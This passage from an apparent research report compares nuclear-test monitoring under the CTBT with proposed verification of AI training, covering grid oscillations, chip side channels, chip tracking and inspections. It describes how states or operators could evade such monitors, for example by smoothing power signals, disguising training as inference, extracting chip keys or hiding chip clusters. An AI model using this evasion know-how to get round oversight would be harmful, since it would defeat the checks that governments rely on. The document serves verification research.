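The IDC processes the data and issues the bulletins. The treaty's Protocol (CTBTO, 2023) leaves "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" to the member states. The IDC can therefore publish an event's time, place and magnitude, but it has no mandate to accuse a state of testing.

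A government that wants more help can have the IDC filter the bulletins by its own criteria. It can also ask IDC experts to help identify the source of a particular event, and the analysis can include recordings from the government's own stations. All other members can see the result, but it formally belongs to the government that asked for it, so IDC experts can do the technical work without the organization taking sides.

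All members have an equal right to the data, raw and processed, but they need trained analysts to use them. Since 2022, the CTBTO has helped 17 states, including Somalia and Latvia in 2025, set up or revive a national data centre. Outside researchers can use the data free of charge under a contract, but only 60 people in 13 countries had such access at the end of 2025.

### What protects the data

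A host state might want to alter a recording that incriminates it. To prevent this, equipment at the station adds a digital signature to each block of data, which is a short code calculated from the data with a secret key stored at the station. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and changing even one value in the data makes the check fail. The public key can't be used to produce signatures, so other states can't forge recordings either. The data remain readable, so the host can confirm that the station is sending nothing else.

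The signature shows that the data have not changed since the station signed them, but not that the sensor was measuring the real ground or air. An operator could, for example, feed clean air into a radionuclide sampler. Tamper switches on vaults and equipment cabinets make this riskier for the operator, and CTBTO staff have the right to visit stations and check the equipment. Operators also calibrate the seismic and infrasound stations every year.

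The best protection is that a large explosion reaches stations in many countries. North Korea's 2017 test registered at 134 IMS stations, and no single government could have altered or suppressed all those recordings. Governments can also compare IMS data with recordings from their own stations. The weak events of June 2020 had much less of this protection, because the evidence for them came mainly from one array.

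No signature can stop a host state from switching off the connection.

### The Russian stations in August 2019

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a missile test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the state nuclear company Rosatom. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that a Kremlin spokesman later appeared to confirm this.

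Two days after the accident, the two nearest radionuclide stations, Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data. Russian officials told the CTBTO that they had "communication and network issues", as Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* reports. Two more stations, Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped on 13 August, according to The Moscow Times (2019).

Accounts differ on how many stations went silent. The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019) counts four, while Webb says only two of Russia's seven were still sending data on 13 August, which would mean five were silent. Five is probably right, because RFE/RL quotes Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, as saying that a fifth station, Peleduy, had resumed operations along with Bilibino.

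Many Western analysts thought Russia had cut the stations off deliberately. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association suggested that it wanted to hide details of the missile's engine, since the mix of isotopes in the air could have revealed something about the design. Pollack (2019), in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, adds that Russia may have wanted to avoid embarrassment and alarm at home. He cites a calculation by his colleague Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, who found it extraordinarily unlikely that five stations would independently stop sending data within days of each other.

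That calculation makes a coincidence very unlikely, but it does not rule out a common cause, such as an order from Moscow or a fault in a link that several stations shared. The stations stopped on at least two different days, which is hard to explain by a single fault. But Bilibino is in the far east of Siberia, outside the plume map that Zerbo had published, so silencing it would have hidden little about the accident. The timing still makes a deliberate interruption more likely, but nobody has proved it.

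On 20 August, Zerbo said that Peleduy and Bilibino were also sending their missing data. This fits what the analyst Anne Pellegrino told DW, that the stations had probably kept recording without sending the data. It would also fit an ordinary communications fault.

Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called the transmission of data "strictly voluntary" and said that the CTBTO's mandate did not cover weapons development. His first point is defensible until the treaty enters into force, when Article IV would oblige member states to provide the data. He was also right that an accident with a missile engine is not a nuclear test, but a state that withholds air samples to hide an accident also weakens monitoring for tests.

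Meanwhile, Russia's weather service reported short-lived fission products, including barium-140, in nearby Severodvinsk. Pollack says this confirmed that the accident involved fission but revealed little else about the engine. A host state can thus keep detailed evidence from other governments for at least a few days, though it can't hide that data are missing.

### From a suspicious signal to an inspection

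Once the treaty is in force, a government that suspects another of testing can ask it for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. It can also ask through the Executive Council, a body of 51 elected member states. Under the treaty, states should try this before they ask for an inspection, but they don't have to.

An inspection request must be based on IMS data, technical information from a state's own satellites and sensors, or both. An informant's report would not be enough by itself. This limits what inspections can do about experiments close to zero yield.

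The accused state has 72 hours to respond when the organization asks it for clarification, and the Council must vote within 96 hours of receiving the inspection request. At least 30 of the 51 members must vote in favour, so 22 members can block an inspection by voting against it or abstaining. The three largest of the six regional groups have 29 seats between them (ten for Africa, ten for North America and Western Europe, and nine for Latin America and the Caribbean), so a request needs support from at least four groups. A powerful state with allies in several regions might well be able to block a request.

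If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting state pay for the preparations and suspend that state's right to ask for inspections. If it approves one, inspectors must arrive in the country within six days of the request and start work within another 72 hours. Speed matters because aftershocks die away and about 70 per cent of any xenon-133 decays in nine days.

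The inspection team may have up to 40 members, or more during drilling, and none may be citizens of the requesting or inspected state. The requesting state can propose an observer. If the inspected state refuses, the inspection report must record the refusal.

The inspection area may not exceed 1,000 square kilometres or stretch more than 50 km in any direction. It must also be continuous, which stops a state from using one inspection to search several separate places, according to a commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The two events recorded near Lop Nor in June 2020 were an estimated 59 km apart, so one inspection could not have covered both. China would not have had to accept two inspections at once either.

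### What inspectors may do

The inspectors start with the least intrusive methods and need the Council's consent for drilling:

| Stage | Methods | Council decision |
|---|---|---|
| First 25 days | Observation and photography, radiation measurements, samples of air, soil and water, recording of aftershocks | At least 30 votes in favour |
| After a progress report, due by day 25 | Also seismic surveys, ground-penetrating radar, and magnetic, gravity and electrical measurements | Continues unless 26 members vote to stop |
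| Drilling | Radioactive samples from underground | At least 26 votes in favour |
| Extension beyond day 60, by up to 70 days | Methods that the team lists in its request | At least 26 votes in favour |

Inspectors can use portable seismometers to locate aftershocks, which narrows the search from hundreds of square kilometres to a much smaller area. They can then test gas from the soil there for xenon and argon-37. Radar and magnetic measurements can reveal buried pipes and cables, and seismic surveys can reveal a cavity or a column of rubble. Drilling into the cavity would provide the best proof.

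The inspected state has considerable control over what the team sees. On the first flight over the area, inspectors may bring only binoculars, cameras and position-finding equipment. A gamma-ray detector would help them find contaminated ground much faster, but they need the state's agreement to bring one on a later flight.

During an on-site inspection, managed-access rules let the inspected state protect secrets unrelated to a nuclear test, but not conceal a violation. The state may cover equipment, limit access to buildings and keep photographs that show unrelated sensitive sites. It may also restrict a radiation detector to showing whether the relevant isotopes are present, because a full spectrum could reveal the composition of a weapon. The state makes the final decision on access, but if it refuses, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance another way.

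A determined government could still delay or obstruct the team. But the inspection report must describe how much access the team received, so obstruction would count against the government when the Council reviews the findings.

The Council then considers whether a state has broken the treaty. The organization can act only by collective decision. The full conference of member states can suspend that state's rights, recommend collective measures or refer the case to the United Nations.

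None of this is available yet. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Kimball therefore calls for voluntary measures between the nuclear powers. He cites a 2023 proposal by Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, that the United States, Russia and China observe each other's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors.

### Rehearsing an inspection

The CTBTO tests the procedures in large field exercises. The first took place at the former Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan in 2008, and the second near the Dead Sea in Jordan in 2014. A third was planned for Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026, with around 150 tonnes of equipment, according to the CTBTO (2025). Sri Lanka had been due to host it but withdrew in February 2025.

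Floyd told Kommersant that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were taking part in the exercise. The organizers wrote a scenario and placed physical evidence in the area, but used no nuclear material. One group played the inspectors, another the inspected state, and others the states that had asked for the inspection. Floyd gave the interview during the exercise, so he had no results to report.

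During these preparations, the CTBTO was still improving its equipment and methods. After a smaller exercise in Hungary in 2024, it bought two generator sets and five containers for sending equipment by air. In late 2025, experts practised finding underground cavities in a cave area in Slovakia, using seismic and electrical measurements. With substantial technical support from China, they also tried using a fibre-optic cable as a long line of vibration sensors. The CTBTO had listed drilling and argon-37 measurement among the gaps in its capabilities, and its new argon-37 system was still being designed at the end of 2025.

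Such an exercise tests logistics, equipment and teamwork well, but it is a weaker test of whether inspectors could find a real explosion, because the organizers choose the evidence and the host country wants the exercise to succeed.

### Money and ageing equipment

The CTBTO's budget for 2025 was $139.3 million, which member states share according to the scale used for UN contributions. The CTBTO says it received about $3.15 billion from 1997 to 2025. About $558 million of this went into the fund for installing and upgrading stations, so running the network and analysing its data has cost far more than building it.

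Member states set the 2026 budget at the same amount, with no allowance for inflation. They also paid more slowly in 2025. By the end of that year, the CTBTO had collected 84.3 per cent of the year's contributions in dollars, down from 95.4 per cent a year earlier, and 83.5 per cent of those in euros, down from 93.4 per cent. Of the 187 members at the time, 104 had paid in full. Once the treaty is in force, a state that owes two full years of contributions will normally lose its vote.

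These shortfalls come while much of the equipment is wearing out. The CTBTO has extended the life of major components but says it cannot keep doing so. In 2025 it worked on 62 projects to replace or renovate equipment and completed 13. The hardest repairs are underwater. At Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, the cable to one group of hydrophones needs repair by ship, which is planned for 2026. To help pay for upkeep, member states gave up $9.9 million they could have taken back from an earlier budget surplus.

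The auxiliary seismic stations have an additional problem, because their host states must pay to operate and maintain them. The CTBTO pays only for transmitting and authenticating the data. Some developing countries cannot afford the upkeep, which helps explain why data availability in this network is among the lowest in the IMS. Grants from the European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan cover part of the gap.

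### Why states host stations without a treaty in force

For most other stations, the CTBTO pays for construction and operation, so hosting one costs a government little. In return, the government receives data from the whole network. Hosting could also help a state win a seat on the Executive Council later, because the treaty makes the number of stations a state hosts one of the criteria for some seats.

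The IMS data also have civilian uses. By the end of 2025, 22 states had tsunami-warning agreements with the CTBTO, most recently Cuba and Peru. Seismic data that arrive within seconds or minutes help warning centres judge the size of an undersea earthquake before the waves reach the coast. Researchers have also used the data to study whale migration, climate change and the monsoon. These uses give governments without nuclear weapons a practical reason to maintain their stations, but they probably matter less to the nuclear powers, which have their own extensive sensor networks.

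States that have not ratified the treaty also take part. The CTBTO certified only one new station in 2025, an infrasound station in China. The United States has donated software for the IDC's analysts.

Russia still operates all 32 of its facilities, and Floyd visited the newest one in early 2026. Russia has its own reasons to continue. Its government says it will not test unless the United States does, and the IMS gives it data on American and Chinese activity from stations that neither country fully controls. If it withdrew its stations, it would lose influence over the network and invite suspicion about its own test site. In 2025, the CTBTO trained Russian station operators at Dubna and worked on replacing equipment at Peleduy and Bilibino, two of the stations that stopped sending data in 2019.

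## Which physical facts make distant monitoring possible, and does AI training share them?

States keep the monitoring stations running by agreement, but what they can record depends on physics. A nuclear test has physical properties that make it unusually easy to detect from far away. Whether a similar network could detect AI training, the long computation that sets a model's parameters, depends on how many of these properties a data centre shares.

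### Five conditions

Nuclear monitoring relies on five physical facts:

- An explosion releases a great deal of energy almost at once, so its signal stands out from the noise.
- Rock, water and air carry the signal across borders, and no government can stop them.
- Fission creates products, such as radioxenon, that hardly form in any other way.
- Earthquakes, mining blasts and isotope plants form a background that analysts can catalogue.
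- Few lawful activities look like a kiloton explosion in hard rock.

Analysts can sometimes identify a nuclear test when one of these conditions is missing, as they did without xenon evidence after North Korea's 2009 test. But all of the conditions weaken as explosions get smaller, which is why the alleged Chinese test of June 2020 is so hard to judge.

### The same energy, spread over a day

Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, has an electrical capacity of about 946 MW for its computing hardware. That figure comes from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking by a research institute that tracks AI. By November 2026 a site at New Carlisle had overtaken it, with 1,037 MW. If Colossus 2 runs at full capacity for a day, it uses

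946 × 10⁶ joules per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 8.2 × 10¹³ joules

or about 19.5 kilotons of TNT. A 20-kiloton bomb releases slightly more than that, but in about a microsecond. While it lasts, the explosion's power is roughly 90 billion times that of the data centre.

In hard rock, such an explosion would have a magnitude of about 5.4 under the Semipalatinsk relation, and stations on several continents would record it. The data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which leaves in warm air or water. Its 946 MW is about as much as the midday sun delivers to one square kilometre of ground. If a wind of 5 metres per second mixed that heat into a stream of air 5 km wide and 1 km high, the air would warm by about 0.03 °C, which is too little for any thermometer network to separate from the weather.

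A data centre does give off other signals, which differ mainly in how far they travel:

| Signal | Rough range | What it reveals | Does it separate training from other computing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat | Visible from orbit in clear weather | That a site is running | No |
| Swings in electricity demand | Nearby substations | Size and rhythm of the load | Partly, unless the operator smooths them |
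| Harmonics | Miles, perhaps tens of miles | Large electronic loads nearby | No |
| Sound | A few kilometres | That fans or turbines are running | No |
| Electromagnetic emission | Centimetres to metres | Activity of individual chips | Yes, in tests |
| Network traffic between chips | Inside the site | How the chips share work | Often |

### Heat, sound, radio and traffic

Heat can be detected from the greatest distance because a satellite can photograph it across any border. In December 2025 SatVu (2025), a British company, released a thermal image with a resolution of 3.5 metres, which it said showed activity inside a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas. The site was a bitcoin mine, whose chips produce heat just as AI chips do, so the image could show that the site was operating but not what for. Clouds also block thermal cameras, and a satellite passes over only briefly. Heat also has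 many other sources. For example, a nuclear power station that supplies 1,000 MW of electricity discards about twice that much as heat.

Sound fades over a much shorter distance. Spreading alone lowers it by 20 decibels with every tenfold increase in distance. If a site's fans and turbines make 70 decibels at 100 metres, spreading reduces that to 30 decibels at 10 km, about the level of a quiet night in the country. The hum changes with the amount of cooling the site needs, and other factories or power stations may make a similar hum.

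Electromagnetic emission can carry much more information, but only over a very short distance. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites earlier work in which the magnetic field around a chip's power cable revealed the structure of the neural network the chip was running. The cable's two wires carry current in opposite directions, so their magnetic fields nearly cancel, and the remaining field weakens with the square of the distance. At 10 metres it is 10,000 times weaker than at 10 centimetres, even before interference from other cables and steel racks.

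Training a model and running a finished one, which is called inference, produce different network traffic. During training, chips repeatedly exchange gradients, which are the adjustments that each chip calculates for the model's parameters. During inference, separate groups of chips can answer separate requests without exchanging anything with each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore lists traffic between chips as one way to distinguish training from inference. But this traffic normally stays on cables inside the site, and an observer who could tap the site's outside connections would mostly find encrypted data. Light traffic on those connections might mean that the site is training a model or that it is running simulations.

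### The power grid as a shared medium

The electricity grid is the closest thing AI training has to the rock and air that carry signals from a nuclear test. All the generators in a connected grid turn in step, at 50 cycles per second in Europe and 60 in North America. They slow down slightly when demand rises and speed up when it falls. Anyone with a precise enough meter can record these changes at a wall socket, even in a neighbouring country on the same grid. The grid of continental Europe extends from Portugal to Turkey.

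Training also makes a site's power demand rise and fall in an unusual rhythm. An ordinary data centre runs many unrelated jobs, so their swings in demand average out. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause together to exchange results, and start again. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US Department of Energy, puts the slow swings from this cycle at 0.1 to 1 Hz. Variations within the calculating phase may add faster swings of 5 to 59 Hz.

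*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates how large the swings could be for 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip drops from 700 watts to about 100. Because the power supply wastes some electricity, the grid has to supply 667 watts less per chip, or 66.7 MW less for all of them. The strength of the basic rhythm also depends on D, the share of each cycle that the chips spend at high power. By the formula that Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, use for a square wave, a total swing ΔP has a basic rhythm with an amplitude of

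A = (2ΔP / π) × sin(πD)

For 66.7 MW and D = 0.8, this gives about 25 MW. The rest of the swing occurs at multiples of the basic frequency. Real swings can be similar in size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* quotes the developers of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, who reported fluctuations "on the order of tens of megawatts" during training.

In July 2025, engineers at Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia, noticed one such signal on a transmission line, where power swings of 10 to 15 MW were repeating at 0.4 Hz. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) traces the swings to a 100 MW data centre. They had been there before, but became noticeable when a nearby line went out of service and all the power flowed through the remaining one. At the next large substation, the swings divided among several lines and transformers.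 The nearest power station, a 700 MW plant, showed no noticeable response. The paper does not say whether the data centre was training AI models.

Larger changes in demand affect the frequency of the whole grid. In May 2025, a cable fault in Dublin caused data centres to cut their demand by 387 MW, and the frequency rose from about 50.02 to 50.341 Hz, according to *From Grid to Chip* (2026). In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand disappeared in Virginia within moments. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025) reports that the frequency rose to only 60.047 Hz, because the eastern North American grid is much larger than Ireland's. Scaled down in proportion, a 15 MW swing would change the frequency by about 0.012 Hz in Ireland and 0.0005 Hz in eastern North America, which is less than the frequency normally varies. The scaling is rough, because a grid responds differently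 to a repeating swing than to a single loss.

Resonance could make the signal stronger. In a simulation, Krajacic and colleagues found that a swing can grow if its frequency matches one of the grid's natural frequencies, depending on where the data centre is connected. They also found that two centres on the same grid can strengthen or partly cancel each other's swings. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), another simulation study, notes that measurements from the next generation of sites are not yet public.

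Even a strong swing stops at the edge of the connected grid. Where direct-current cables link separate grids, converters control how much power crosses and normally do not pass on the frequency. Ireland, Great Britain and continental Europe have separate grids linked this way, as do Texas and the rest of the United States. A swing in Inner Mongolia would not reach a meter in France, whereas xenon from North Korea's 2006 test probably reached northern Canada.

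### Who can measure the swings?

Utilities use phasor measurement units (PMUs), which typically report the voltage and current at a substation 30 or 60 times a second. Jenkins (2026) explains in *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers*, written for the Department of Energy, that PMUs work well for slow swings but can miss or distort fast ones. In October 2024, PMU data in Texas showed a load swinging by 25 MW at 7.5 Hz, but a recorder that sampled the electrical wave itself showed a swing of 50 MW at about 23 Hz. The PMU reported only 30 times a second, so it could not correctly represent swings faster than 15 Hz. The load was mining cryptocurrency, so this is not an example of AI training either.

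Utilities own the instruments, and no treaty requires them to share the recordings with other governments. The utilities often lack good measurements themselves. ESIG's *Large Load Disturbance Events*, a report from an association of grid specialists, recommends high-resolution meters at each large facility as well as on the lines that feed it. A foreign state could usually measure only the frequency at a wall socket, which is nearly the same across the grid and so gives little help in locating a source.

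Private companies can measure harmonics more widely. These are extra waves at multiples of the grid frequency, which electronic equipment creates when it draws current unevenly. In late 2024, Bloomberg analysed data from about a million home sensors run by Whisker Labs. More than three quarters of the highly distorted readings were within 50 miles of large data-centre activity, according to DatacenterDynamics' *AI data centers causing distortions in US power grid*. This link is hard to interpret without knowing how many of all the sensors were within that distance.

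County figures from the same data are more persuasive. CleanTechnica reports that in the average US county, 1.7 per cent of sensors had at least one monthly reading above 8 per cent distortion. In Prince William County, Virginia, which had more than 1,000 MW of data centres, the share was about 6 per cent, and nearly all of those sensors were within 7 miles of a centre. In York County, more than 80 miles from the nearest large centre, distortion averaged less than 3 per cent. Even if data centres cause the difference, the harmonics come from the centres' power electronics and do not show what the chips are computing.

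### Smoothing the signal away

Grid operators think the swings endanger their equipment and want to limit them. Chatterjee and colleagues list several proposed rules. The Texas operator would forbid repeated changes of more than 10 MW within five seconds. Alberta's limit is far stricter, at less than 16 kW in any 100 milliseconds. Under that rule, a load that rises and falls once a second could swing by at most 80 kW, less than a hundredth of what Dominion measured.

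Engineers already have ways to meet such limits. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) proposes a power supply that absorbs the fluctuations before they reach the grid. *EasyRider* (2026) describes another, for a single rack of chips, that reduces the draw from the grid gradually over tens of seconds when the chips' demand drops by 80 per cent within milliseconds. Absorbing the fluctuations takes little energy storage. A one-second dip of 66.7 MW amounts to 19 kilowatt-hours, about a third of what an electric car's battery holds. Software can also fill the dips. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a program that gives waiting chips extra work so that they keep drawing power.

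An operator who installs this equipment hides the rhythm of training unintentionally and with the utility's approval. By contrast, a state that tries to muffle a nuclear test has to dig a huge cavity, with no innocent reason for doing so. Some future AI sites may not use the public grid at all. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that the developers of the largest proposed AI campuses intend to operate their own off-grid power supplies.

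### Can any signal prove that a site is training?

At very close range, power use reveals the type of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a coil to measure the current supplied to a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training was easiest to recognize while the chip was updating the model's parameters. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, and an improved detector still caught at least 99 per cent of the disguised training in three of them.

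A power meter on a whole facility may be enough to detect AI training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method that follows the repeating cycle of training even as the cycle's speed drifts. With two or more readings a second, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Over a full day, it detected at least 87 per cent of the runs that used the most effective of eight disguises. These results are promising, but the power data were simulated. The meter also has to be at the site, so the operator or the host government must allow it.

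More fundamentally, a power signal is less dependable than radioxenon because engineers can change it. Any fission explosion produces xenon-133, whatever its designers want, and the isotope's half-life is fixed. The rhythm of power use during training depends on how engineers currently divide the work among chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as the two grow more alike. A detector that works well in 2026 might therefore need frequent retraining.

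### A background that keeps changing

The main sources of background signals in nuclear monitoring change slowly. Faults stay in the same place, and the important isotope plants are few enough to list. By contrast, there were more than 11,000 data centres worldwide in early 2024, according to a count cited by Krajacic and colleagues, and Uptime Intelligence has identified over 350 projects of more than 100 MW announced since early 2021. Individual sites change too. Mishra and colleagues studied a data centre whose oscillations were mainly at 0.7 Hz in its first summer, most often at 0.2 Hz after that, and at 0.4 Hz nearly a year after it opened. They could not explain the changes from the measurements and concluded that the site's "normal behavior" was difficult to define.

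*From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) argues that AI training loads the grid differently from any earlier industry, because its demand is so large and changes in fast, synchronized steps. If so, training should be easier to recognize. But other equipment can produce parts of the same pattern. Arc furnaces and particle accelerators have long caused large swings in demand. In a 2023 case listed in *From Grid to Chip*, a data centre's demand pulsed once a second because of a fault in how its power electronics cycled, not because of its computing.

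Lawful training is a bigger problem than any of these lookalikes. Any nuclear test would break the treaty, but companies legally train AI models every day on the same chips that a forbidden run would use. An agreement might ban only runs above a certain size, or runs without specified safeguards. Heat and power signals can't show whether a company has followed a safety procedure. The size of a run is also hard to judge, because a smaller site can do the same run over a longer time. A 100 MW site uses as much energy in 95 days as Colossus 2 uses in ten.

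### Large sites are easy to see

Developers have to build gigawatt data centres in the open. Satellite images show the halls, substations, gas turbines and cooling equipment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Most centres take 18 to 30 months to complete, so analysts have many chances to photograph one. In April 2025 the developer of a centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image from that month showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the first Colossus site, where the report says xAI had permits for 15.

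Analysts can also estimate a site's capacity by counting its cooling units. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI combines these counts with permits and sometimes uses thermal video from drones to find out when a site starts running. Epoch AI says about 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, that means a range of roughly 680 to 1,320 MW. Yield estimates for North Korea's 2017 test vary by more than that. Distant monitoring of this kind already works fairly well for a rule that depends only on a site's size.

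Imagery works best when somebody already knows where to look. The Federation of American Scientists says it may not be feasible to find even a very large data centre from images alone, because many look like ordinary warehouses. In November 2025, Epoch AI's map covered an estimated 15 per cent of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch was expanding its search at the time, but it says sites below 100 MW remain harder to find and together account for a significant amount of power. Seismic stations, by contrast, monitor the whole planet without an advance list of places to watch.

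Electrical power is also only a rough guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* put Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 170 MW in November 2026. That is 18 per cent of the power of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives Horinger only 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, which is less than half as much per megawatt. To estimate computing capacity from power, an analyst has to know which chips are inside, and they are not visible from above.

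Even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity would not show what it computes. Epoch AI notes that a large data centre may run many jobs at once or divide its chips among several customers. The same building could train a new model one week and answer users' questions the next, with no change in its roof, turbines or cooling towers.

Algorithms and finished models give off no signal. A better training method may fit in a few pages of text, and it lets the same chips achieve more without using more power. A bomb design gives off no signal either, but its owner still needs uranium or plutonium and, for most advanced designs, a test. A finished AI model, by contrast, is usable as it is. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. It fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes. Whoever receives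 the copy can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train, at a site too small to stand out in a satellite image.

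## Could a standing monitoring network for AI be built, and what would it need?

A seismic station in Kazakhstan can record an explosion in China whether or not China agrees. Most proposed sensors for AI would sit inside data centres or on the chips, so the operator and its government would have to allow their installation and keep them running. A state that switched off its own IMS stations could not stop stations elsewhere from recording a large explosion. If it switched off the sensors in its data centres, other governments would notice but would have no other good way to measure what the chips were computing.

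The closer nuclear precedent is therefore the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check declared nuclear material inside civil plants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), adapts the agency's framework to AI, drawing on 18 expert interviews. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, covers much of the same material and estimates how soon each method could be ready. Both studies assume that the cheater would be a capable government, and Scher and Thiergart imagine it spending billions of dollars on evasion.

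### Four things to check

Baker and colleagues limit their study to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. To be confident that a state follows a rule about such work, inspectors would have to establish four things:

- The state trained and ran its declared models in the way it described.
- Those models, and the data and code behind them, obey the rule.
- Its known data centres do no other large-scale work.
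- It has no large hidden clusters of chips.

A state that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching each of the first three kinds of violation, but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster, the whole system would have little better than a 30 per cent chance of catching that state.

The study proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four points. One uses security features in the chips, another uses separate devices that tap the cables between chips, and a third uses separate sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but many of these technologies have not yet been built or tested against a determined attacker.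 They expect that a state could get around the three technical layers until research progresses substantially. They treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a state can evade them.

### Finding and counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking AI chips instead of data centres. Most data centres do work unrelated to AI, and several small sites can train one model together, whereas new AI chips come from fewer than 20 factories.

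Each state would declare its chips and their locations, and inspectors would visit to check the identity of a random sample. Suppose a state has declared 100,000 chips at one site but has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors look for 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Cameras and guarded exits would make it harder to move chips between visits.

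A chip could also help prove its location. Servers around the world would send it messages and time the replies. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 km of the server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, much as IMS stations sign their data. If the state extracted the key, another computer could reply from the declared location while the chip ran somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough.

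Baker and colleagues are just as doubtful about the security of chips in general. They mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security component in 2020. A government could also have its engineers insert a weakness while a chip is being designed or made. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, by the study's estimate. That is nearly forty times what the CTBTO received from 1997 to 2025.

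A cheaper option is to put a small secure processor next to each existing chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody opens it. Researchers call this design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The processor could report the chip's location, record its work or block it from connecting to other chips. The processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, which makes it easier for both sides to examine. But technicians have to find a chip before they can fit the device.

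### Checking what known chips compute

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The operator would save copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and settings. Inspectors would choose a few segments at random, run them again on other chips and compare the results with the saved copies. This takes far less computing than repeating the whole run. But small differences are normal, and a dishonest operator might use them to create a false record that passes the test.

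The inspectors would also need a data centre that both sides trust. In Baker and colleagues' design, the inspectors supply and operate the chips, while the inspected state controls everything that leaves the building, including storage devices and radio waves. The state could then be fairly sure that nobody was stealing its model, and the inspectors could be fairly sure that nobody had tampered with their equipment.

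Even a perfect match shows only that the declared run took place. To rule out other work, inspectors would add up all the verified work and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time. The sum is imprecise because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart describe a run that needs 10²⁵ operations on paper but takes 1.5 × 10²⁵ in practice. An operator who avoided the repetition could still report 1.5 × 10²⁵ and use the remaining 0.5 × 10²⁵ for a secret run half as large as the declared one.

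Inspectors could instead limit how fast groups of chips exchange data. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of about 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. A group that answers questions in text needs to send out very little data, and a link running at one megabyte per second can carry a few hundred thousand tokens (fragments of words) a second. But if the groups worked together to train a model with a trillion parameters, each would have to send about two terabytes of adjustments to the model at every exchange, which would take 23 days over the same link.

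This method needs no access to the operator's code and works with existing technology. It would hinder groups that need faster links to handle images or video. Researchers are also finding ways to train models with much less communication, so inspectors might have to lower the limit repeatedly.

Gargiulo and Kulp, as well as Kimpson and colleagues, tested power-based detectors in 2026 that could alert inspectors to a change in the kind of computing work. Baker and colleagues consider sorting work by power use too coarse to verify a rule against a particular kind of training. To improve it, Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector read an approved job's code once, while recording its power use, and return only if later readings no longer match.

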